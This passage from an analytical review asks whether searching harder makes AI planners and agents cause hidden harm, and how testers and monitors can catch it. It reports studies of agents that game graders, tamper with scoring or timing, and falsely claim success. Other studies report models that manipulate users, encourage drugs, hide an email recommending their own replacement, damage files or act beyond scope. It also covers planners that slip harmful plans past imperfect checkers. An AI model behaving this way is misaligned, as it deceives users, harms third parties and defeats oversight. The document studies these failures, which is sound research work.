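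RobertM also objects that, by this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Replying to the critique, one of the study's authors agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. According to another reply, inconsistency is still reassuring because a model with mostly inconsistent errors is unlikely to pursue the same unwanted goal across many copies and over long periods.

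Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question also has a weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does. The scatter in the answers might then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Another critique, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), separates agents that lose track of a warning they read earlier, agents that never check for a hazard, and agents that understand the danger and go ahead. It proposes repeating the warning just before the decision, or giving the agent a chance to ask for information, to see which failures disappear. The author expects lost warnings to explain most of the inconsistency but had not tested this. If that guess is right, most of these failures are accidents that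 a reminder would prevent with almost no effect on how well the agent does the task.

The choice of tasks matters more to the dispute about planners than any of these objections. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted fairly well, so there was little to gain from doing the wrong thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink. Their results are evidence about how AI systems fail when damage earns them nothing, but can't show how often damage is rewarded.

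### Accidents by language-model agents

Agents that can run commands on people's computers have accidentally damaged their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses users' reports of such damage. The most common operation was writing to files, in 44 per cent of reports. For example, an agent might replace working code with placeholders or erase a file's contents. In 42 per cent of reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. The data could not be recovered in 40 per cent of the cases where the outcome was known. While installing a server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the settings and access tokens for every other server.

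It is hard to see how losing those settings could have helped with the installation. But user reports don't show how often such accidents happen, and they leave out damage that nobody noticed, which is probably more common when the task appears to have gone well.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures damage and success separately. It gave 11 language models 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorised. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as asked but also add an unrequested comment to an internal ticket. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs.

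On the tasks with clear instructions, most unauthorised changes occurred in failed runs. Such changes occurred in 4.1 per cent of successful runs and, calculating from the published totals, about 35 per cent of failed ones. One mistake can cause both outcomes, since an agent that edits the wrong calendar entry has failed at the task and changed something it shouldn't have. Keeping only the successful runs would therefore have reduced the frequency of unauthorised changes, giving a relative risk below 1.

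Comparing models also shows little relation between achieving the goal and making unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the success rate and the rate of unauthorised changes is only about 0.07, although the models' success rates were too similar for this to be a strong test.

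Instructing agents to confirm changes before making them, however, lowered success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points in three models while reducing the damage by 52 to 71 per cent. Much of the loss in success probably came from agents stopping to ask about harmless changes. If so, it reflects unnecessary checks rather than how much the damage had helped the agents succeed. Having agents preview their changes lowered success rates less, but clearly reduced damage in only one of the three models.

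The damage looks less accidental in some command-line tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a script that would append one file to another and could be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One solution copied the text and then emptied the source file. The script passed every test, but the user lost the contents of the source file, which nobody had asked the agent to change.

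Four leading agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an average of 95.1 per cent of 150 such tasks, 58.2 per cent with the specified damage and 37.0 per cent without it. These are not base rates, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks that led to damage. They had a model reword ordinary tasks up to five times, until a weaker agent both succeeded and did the damage, and then kept the 150 best examples. The first rewording was enough in only 16 or 21 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote it.

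The tests gave no credit for emptying the file, so the damage earned nothing in the official score. But emptying it was a quick way to meet the requirement about repeated runs, and a more careful script would have needed some other record of what it had already copied. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes similar shortcuts by agents that operate a computer. Some deleted everything in a directory to ensure a clean start, and others synchronised two folders by deleting files from one that were missing from the other. Deleting everything removes leftovers that might make the task fail, so an agent trained on task success could gain a little from it, even if no test rewards deletion.

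## Experiments in which the hidden harm raised the agent's score

Deleting a folder to get a clean start helps an agent only a little, but some objectives reward damage much more. Researchers have trained agents to raise average traffic speed, sales or thumbs-up ratings, and then measured something the objective left out, such as how long people spend travelling or whether a sales pitch is true. In many of these experiments, the score and the damage rose together. In some, the agent needed the damage to get its score, while in others the damage only came with something else the agent needed.

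### Harm that came along with the gains

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each proxy and recorded a "true" reward that was not used in training. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks.

| Task | Proxies tested | Proxies for which larger networks lowered the true reward |
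|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 |
| Dosing insulin | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at some network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic experiment, the proxy reward was high average speed, although the aim was short commutes. The agent controlled some of the cars that had to join a busy motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars parked on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway, which had far more cars, kept up its speed, so the average speed rose. The average commute got longer because some passengers were stuck on the slip road.

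Two other losses look less like damage, because many people would prefer what the larger agent did. One pandemic proxy left out political cost, and the larger agent tightened restrictions before an outbreak was visible. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it lost true reward because the public may resent rules that seem unnecessary. In the insulin task, the proxy measured health risk instead of the patient's expected costs, which determined the true reward. The larger agent reduced the risk further, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

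In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. With that proxy, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. The count of five in nine therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter makes the agents stronger with larger networks or with longer training.

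Pan and colleagues also checked how proxy and true reward correlated across repeated runs of the same agent. The correlation was positive in every setting they checked except the one with the average-speed proxy. The true reward still fell in some of the settings where the correlation was positive.

The harms in this study are selected but not aimed at. Stopping the car raises the average speed, but the passengers' lateness does not, since stopping an empty car would have raised it just as much. Public anger and the cost of insulin don't affect the agent's score either.

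### Sales, votes and engagement

The experimenters chose average speed as a proxy because it was faulty, whereas organisations already try to increase sales, votes and engagement. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, compared two messages at a time and chose one. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages, and a second also taught them to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

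The objective counted only the audience's choices, so El and Zou separately had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content, and they compared its judgements with those of human raters. These are the results for false claims under the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | False claims before training | False claims after training | Relative risk |
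|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 1.1 |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 1.4 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 1.3 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | 1.3 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | 2.9 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | 0.7 |

The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The sales figures come from two Llama models trained with different methods, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, so neither pair describes a single trained model.

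Five of the six models in the table made more false claims after training, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The exception is Llama on social media, which won more engagement while making fewer false claims. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models.

It's less clear that the false claims produced the gains. Under the first method, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales (0.08 points), yet its false claims rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Llama gained 6.3 points with the same method, but its false claims rose only from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case has at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each of the two trained versions. With so few data points, almost any case where both gains and harms rise will show a strong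 correlation.

The examples support both explanations. A trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description mentioned no silicone, which probably helped to sell it. Another trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. The higher number is unlikely to have attracted many readers, so this may be ordinary carelessness that the training made worse. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two explanations.

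Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales was not just a quirk of the simulated buyers. But the claim that the case was silicone would presumably have appealed to them just as much if it had been true. As with Sober's red marbles, the training selects for whatever persuades the audience, and it rewards false claims when they happen to be persuasive.

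### Harm that the agent used

An agent has more reason to cause a harm when the harm itself raises its score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained Llama model to get positive feedback from simulated users. The objective didn't include the users' welfare. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers then trained it towards the conversations that users rated highly and away from those they rated poorly.

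In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give poor feedback if the model mentions the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It also learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

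Most of this behaviour was rare or absent before training and appeared within a few rounds. The method only reinforced small random differences between the model's own answers and had no special mechanism for finding manipulative strategies. Several models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

The causal incentive test divides the harms in these settings into aimed-at and selected harms. When a user is considering smoking, the agent's advice affects the rating through the smoking itself, so the smoking is a means to the score and the harm is aimed-at. In the booking task, the user's false belief is a means to the score, but the failed trip is not, because the user gives the rating before the trip falls through. Conversations about drug use consist of a single exchange, so the user rates the encouragement before any relapse can happen. The relapse is therefore a selected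 harm, although the rating rewards the encouragement that leads to it.

Williams and colleagues accept that the smoking setting is unrealistic, and that most people who talk to a chatbot about addiction would not reward it for encouraging the addiction. They therefore ran a version in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background details about each user, and could do so even when those details didn't describe them as gullible.

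Whether a harm raises the score can depend on the user. In the toy model's terms, $\Delta$ was positive for one user in 50 and presumably negative for the rest. Encouraging everybody to take drugs would have lowered the average rating, so a correlation across all users would suggest that the score discourages the harm. But a model that can tell the users apart can still raise its score by encouraging drug use only among those for whom $\Delta$ is positive.

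Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the conversations about drugs, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. As in the heroin story, when one plan was blocked, the search found a similar one.

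When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, so this reasoning is weak evidence about the model's aims. The incentive test is more informative, but it concerns optimal policies, and a model may be far from optimal after a few rounds of training.

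### Shortcuts by frontier models

Larger commercial models do something similar on technical tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that tests new models, describes OpenAI's o3 cheating on programming and research problems. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored by the scoring code and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

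How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, METR's broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. In one RE-Bench task, every run contained some cheating. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

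o3 could recognise what it was doing. After one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by MIRI, reprints the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt. The figure was also 80 per cent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt the differences could be chance, but cheating was clearly the usual outcome under all of them. Among the people whom METR paid to attempt its tasks, who also earned more for higher scores, it knows of only one comparable case.

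Even if o3 knew that the user would object, its aim was a high score, not the user's loss. It falsified the measurement to get that score, and the user's failure to get a fast program was a consequence. METR also points out that o3 receives no reward for its scores in these tests, so the cheating is probably a habit from training, where it was rewarded. So far METR considers most of this behaviour fairly benign, because the resulting programs tend to fail in obvious ways.

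In July 2026, OpenAI agents pursuing a benchmark score harmed a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' reasoning showed they knew this was out of scope and unethical.

### How training and difficulty change the rate

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Fixed rules flagged any run in which a model skipped required work, used the grader's files or tampered with the scoring. The rate of flagged runs ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

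Only some of these shortcuts would hurt a user. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which normally takes about eight steps. It found a file containing the correct answers and copied them in two steps. In another run, R1-Zero had to train and test a statistical model. It invented plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty file in place of the model, so anyone who relied on those figures would have had no model.

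To study the effect of training, Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good examples, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The two training processes also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

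*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with four pairs of models. In every pair, the version with more reinforcement learning cheated more, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43 per cent on the others. Part of the increase comes from greater ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

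Task difficulty also affects the rate. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median length of an honest solution rose from 12 steps to 23. The rate rose in all 13 models, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent in R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the latter increase alone could be due to chance. The toy model predicts the increase if $\Delta$ is the effort that a shortcut saves, because a harder task makes $\Delta$ larger.

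The shortcuts did little to help the models complete the tasks correctly. When Thaman closed most of the loopholes, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of tasks completed correctly only fell from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and had the highest success rate. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and shortcuts was only about 0.26. The models could nearly always have completed the tasks without cheating, much as the planners in the rug and puddle experiments could have completed theirs without doing the damage. Cheating mostly gave the models a quicker route to an acceptable result.

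More reasoning has a weaker effect than more training. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, all six models with adjustable reasoning cheated more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning. Evidence on general capability is also mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models mostly cheated more and one in which they cheated less. These results don't fit a simple rule that better planners always do more hidden harm.

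Two of the settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come close to directly testing whether a harm occurs because it benefits the model. In one, a model works in customer service and has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. In the other, a model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing either the email assistant (the model itself) or an assistant for the messaging program Slack. The researchers measure how much more often the model hides the email when it recommends replacing the email assistant. Only the difference counts as cheating, so carelessness that affects both cases equally doesn't raise the rate. However, the researchers treat negative differences as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate.

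### The objection that researchers choose tasks where harm pays

People who think hidden harms are incidental can accept all these results and still object that researchers went looking for the harms. Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty proxies themselves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven frontier agents. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* chose "the most hackable task". In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector on cheating runs by agents that had been instructed to cheat.

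The way researchers find cases can add to the problem. On RE-Bench, METR first looked for suspiciously high scores, a method that favors finding cheating that worked. METR then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. It found many more attempts, a lot of which had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

A simple product shows what these studies can measure. Let $p$ be the share of tasks in which a harmful shortcut would raise the score, and $r$ the share of those tasks in which the agent takes it. The frequency of such harm is then

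$$f=p\,r.$$

*BAITBENCH* fixes $p$ at 1 and measures $r$. If agents took shortcuts at the same rate in ordinary work, the harm would occur in about 0.6 per cent of tasks when one task in a hundred offered a shortcut, and in about 17 per cent when three in ten did. The experiments therefore show that harm can raise an agent's score and that agents often take the shortcut when it does, but they provide almost no evidence about the value of $p$ in ordinary work.

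Some of the evidence is less open to the objection. METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating, so the 0.7 per cent rate on HCAST doesn't come from planted traps. Thaman writes that the paper's benchmark contains no deliberately planted exploits and copies common practice in testing AI agents, where the grader's files are often within the agent's reach. But Thaman also says the main tasks were designed to bring out reward hacking under pressure. The rates are probably a fair guide to how agents behave on badly secured tests, but a poor guide to how they behave on work that isn't graded automatically.

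The closest thing to a figure from ordinary use comes from the research group Transluce, whose results Rogero summarises. Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2 per cent of sessions. This gives some indication of how often such behaviour occurs but is weaker evidence of why, since an agent can also report a false success by mistake.

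Published cases may also leave out harm, because researchers can report only the cheating that somebody noticed. Most of the cases in these studies were easy to notice once someone looked. METR thinks its counts may be considerable underestimates, and Thaman treats the benchmark's rates as lower bounds. These figures exclude any damage that neither the grader nor the researcher thought to measure.

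The objection is weakest against the objectives in the persuasion studies, because people already want more sales, votes and positive feedback. Williams and colleagues cite companies that retrain chatbots on their users' reactions. The audiences in these studies were invented, but even when only a few users rewarded bad advice, the model in Williams and colleagues' study learned to single them out.

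## How the answer changes the testing of plans

Testers can sometimes measure a harm that a planner's model leaves out. For example, a factory scheduler's model may not include groundwater, but testers can put a gauge in a well. They still have to decide which plans to test, and the right choice depends on whether the search favours plans that drain the well.

### What 300 harmless plans show

The easiest method is to draw plans at random, try them somewhere safe and count the harmful ones. If a fraction $b$ of all plans is harmful, the chance that $n$ random plans are all harmless is $(1-b)^n$. For $b=0.01$ and $n=300$, that is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees 300 harmless plans in a row can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all plans are harmful. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 harmless plans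 in a row.

If the harm is incidental, the same limit holds for the plans the planner chooses, however hard it searches. If the search selects for the harm, the limit does not apply to the chosen plans, which are the ones people will carry out. In the earlier example of choosing from the top 1 per cent, the relative risk was 32, so a base rate of 1 per cent becomes 32 per cent among the chosen plans.

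A bigger random sample could make up for this in principle. If the relative risk might be 32, the tester would need about 9,600 harmless plans in a row to show that fewer than 1 per cent of chosen plans are harmful. But the tester would also need to know that the relative risk is no higher than 32, and an ordinary maximiser, unlike a quantilizer, has no such limit. Testing the planner's own choices requires far fewer plans. If 32 per cent of those choices are harmful, a sample of eight will include a harmful one about 95 per cent of the time.

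Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The estimate could fail if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Giving the car a planner that searches harder also changes the conditions, even if the roads and the other drivers stay the same.

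### Testing at the effort used in deployment

Even a test of the right planner can mislead if it uses a weaker search than the planner will use in practice. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to open a drawer. At each step the planner drew 256 action sequences, scored them with a reward model trained on human judgements, and carried out a weighted average of them. The lower the temperature setting, the more strongly the weights favoured the top scores. With 300 human judgements, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20.

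A tester who used the gentle setting would have reported a perfect record. The tester would not have spotted the problem from the reward model's accuracy either, because across the experiments the model agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the judgements held back from training. Harder search doesn't always lower the true return. With 2,000 computer-generated judgements, it raised the true return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but cut it from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task.

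A short inequality explains why the amount of search matters. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the planner's own proposals, and let $s$ measure how far the planner's choice departs from picking among them evenly. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$|\text{true gain}-\text{predicted gain}|\;\le\;\sigma_e\,s.$$

If the planner picks the single best of $N$ proposals, $s=\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 16 for 256 proposals and 160 for 25,600. The same errors can therefore do up to ten times as much damage after a hundredfold increase in search, so a test at the old level of search doesn't cover the new level. Testers need to repeat the test whenever the planner gets more computing time, examines more candidates or starts from better proposals.

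The inequality also implies that testers should measure the errors on the planner's own proposals. Bakshi and Bose estimated $\sigma_e$ from 100 ranked pairs of these proposals and limited the search accordingly. This kept 86 to 94 per cent of the return the robot would have earned without searching. They ranked the pairs by true return, which nobody could do for a deployed robot, so in practice a person would have to rank them. They warn that the method cannot detect a bias the reward model shares with that person. If neither accounts for groundwater, the ranked pairs will not reveal that the well is running dry.

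Testing may show that the best response is to search less. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies language models that keep writing programs until one passes an imperfect set of tests. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from accepting a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free.

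### Ammann's safeguards

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI don't rely on testing alone. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by pointing to several safeguards, which differ in how well they protect against harms that a planner seeks out.

The main safeguard is a conservative model, which sets limits on what may happen without predicting it exactly. It might establish only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that limit always holds, it protects against selected harm as well as incidental harm, because even the strongest search cannot find a plan that breaks it. Random testing cannot provide that guarantee. But if the limit fails in one case in a thousand, a strong search may find the exceptions. A limit on temperature also does not protect groundwater, unless the model at least includes groundwater as an unknown.

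Being cautious about the effects a model includes is a poor substitute for adding the ones it omits. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, studied the design of genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell carry out a logical operation. A simulator that needed little computing power predicted how well each circuit would work but ignored, among other things, how much it would slow the cell's growth. Flynn tried several cautious ways of scoring designs, such as judging each one by its worst results across eight versions of the simulator. Of 608 choices, cautious scoring improved 61, worsened 137 and left 410 unchanged. How much the versions disagreed about a design was almost unrelated to how badly it did on the measures that the simulator left out.

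Ammann's second safeguard is a short time horizon. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the trusted controller can recover. This helps against incidental harm, because a model's errors have little time to build up. It helps less against selected harm that accumulates slowly. For example, a schedule that lowers the water table by a millimetre a day would pass every short check if the model leaves out groundwater.

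Planning only a short way ahead can also cause damage. In one of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and its planner looked 20 steps ahead. Even with a perfect reward model, harder search lowered the robot's return from 575 to 396, because it usually fell over after the 20 steps the planner considered.

Agents seem less likely to take illegitimate shortcuts in short tasks. Thaman found that they rarely did so in tasks of one or two steps, and that the rate rose sharply at five. But Thaman attributes the rise to the kind of step. Agents could check their own work in the first four steps but not in the fifth or sixth, so splitting a long task into short pieces may not help if the pieces are just as hard to check.

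The third safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to the fallback system when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the fallback has to suit the setting, since nobody can switch off a car's controller on the road. Monitoring works well against plans that miss their goal, because the system ends up somewhere the model did not predict, but it works badly against hidden harm that leaves every modelled variable on course. If developers also adjust the planner to trigger fewer alarms, they will favour harmful plans that keep the readings normal. Sensors for things outside the model, such as the gauge in the well, would protect against selected harm too, provided that they give a warning before the damage is permanent.

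Another of Ammann's suggestions, aimed at hidden messages, is for the verifier to require a proof that a solution is the only correct one. This would limit selection directly. The AI system could only give that answer or decline, so its search could not favour harmful answers over harmless ones. But most practical tasks have an enormous number of acceptable plans, so no such proof is possible for them.

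### Whether useful limits exist

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, thinks the approach fails because of the conservative model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. One proposal would require proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

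In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that conservative limits can be both correct and useful. A model that allows for anything is always correct, but a planner that must be safe in every case the model allows can do nothing. Another commenter asked how anyone would set a conservative limit on human psychology. Someone suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits and letting the AI system send one bit at a time, but added that nobody knows what the number should be.

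*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* points out that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money even without AI, so if such proofs were close to practical, several should already exist. Supporters reply that the tools are improving quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. But that figure covers software proofs, where the objection is weakest, and better proofs do not establish limits on what can happen in a river or a hospital.

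Hatfield-Dodds's objection matters more if the search favours the places where a model is wrong. In an open domain, designers will have to relax the limits until useful plans can pass, and every limit they relax too far leaves a weakness that a strong search can find. A co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal replied that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness, so only proof is enough. This argument relies on the selection view, and it also applies to weaknesses in the world model.

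### Checks that the planner can search against

A check can also become less reliable when developers use its results to shape the system being checked. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers schemes in which one AI system helps to train or check another. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper when developers optimize the main system against the helper's output. It subjectively rates the risk as high when the helper supplies the reward for training and low to medium when the helper only audits the result. Even auditing can favor systems that exploit the auditor to some extent if developers use its findings to decide which training runs to abandon.

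The essay assumes that helpers have weaknesses to exploit, and its best evidence for this comes from Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games. The opponent could still exploit KataGo when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still fail if a planner keeps submitting harmful plans. Suppose the checker catches 99 of every 100 plans that would drain the well. If 1 per cent of the proposed plans would drain it, only about one approved plan in 10,000 would. But if the planner's 300 best-scoring plans would all drain the well, and it submits the next one after each rejection, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent.

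Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured something similar in programs for graphics chips. Three language models, which nobody had asked to cheat, revised the programs over 10 to 15 rounds, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored better on a few test cases. Of the 53 clear improvements in the final programs, 16 did not carry over to a case that the search had never used, though Gallego judged two of those innocent because the chip had no speed left to gain. One program ran about eight times faster than the original on the test cases but 10 per cent slower on the unused one.

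Gallego also proves how many test cases are enough to keep a score trustworthy when the search learns from it. If the search receives only a yes or no in each of ten rounds, about 530 cases guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the score is inflated by no more than a tenth of its range. With the detailed timings that the models received, the figure is about 67,000, and a typical task had three cases. The practical alternative is to keep some measurements out of the search. This takes care, because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the case kept out of the search, and models wrote special code for it.

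### An experiment that would separate the views

Suppose a planner must schedule a week of factory work so that 100 orders ship at the lowest cost. The simulator tracks groundwater, but the planner's model and safety specification leave it out. Testers run the planner many times, letting it compare 10, 1,000 or 100,000 schedules per run, and record how often the chosen schedule drains the well. They record the same rate for schedules that also ship 100 orders but come from experienced human schedulers or from a weak search that stops at the first workable schedule.

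The two groups should match on orders shipped but not on cost, since matching them on cost could hide the effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with picking the best of $n$ answers and found that the two methods had similar true quality at the same proxy score. Plans from strong and weak searches might likewise do similar damage at the same cost, even if usually only the strong search gets the cost that low.

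| Result as search effort grows | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Chosen plans drain the well more and more often than the comparison plans | The search selects for the harm |
| Both groups drain it about equally often at every effort | The harm is incidental |
| Both groups drain it more often when the task is to ship 150 orders | The harm comes with the achievement |
| Chosen plans drain it less often than the comparison plans | The search avoids the harm |

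A second version of the task, in which well water costs the factory as much as mains water, would test the mechanism. Draining the well would no longer save money, so if the selection view is right, most of the difference between the groups should disappear. If it remains, something else must link the harm to the score, such as a tendency for unfamiliar schedules to be both overrated and harmful.

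Testers would need only about 435 plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harm from 5 to 10 per cent. Finding comparison plans is harder. If only the strongest search can produce plans that ship 200 orders, weaker searches provide no equally successful plans to compare them with. This method therefore cannot test the most ambitious tasks, where holders of the selection view expect the most harm.

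Flynn has come closest to running this test. Language models proposed designs for one yeast circuit with varying amounts of search, and Flynn scored the same chosen designs on growth and on how clearly the circuit's on and off signals differed, neither of which the low-compute simulator calculated. Each score is the shortfall from the best available design, where 0 is the best design and 1 the worst. With more search, the designs got worse on growth, where the shortfall rose from 0.56 to 0.67, but better on signal clarity, where it fell from 0.31 to 0.20.

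Flynn picked that circuit because the two measures were known to behave differently there, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is. Across all the circuits, the design that the less complete simulator scored highest typically ranked at the 55th percentile for growth, where a random design would average the 50th. On that measure the typical harm looks incidental, although the top designs for the yeast circuits did much worse. Using about a third of the budget to recheck the top designs with the more complete simulator cut the average excess shortfall from 0.305 to 0.016, though Flynn chose that share using the same data. This remedy depends on somebody knowing that growth matters.

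None of this included a comparison group of equally good designs from a weaker search. Flynn's growth scores were also calculated from measurements of single genetic components, because nobody built and tested the whole circuits.

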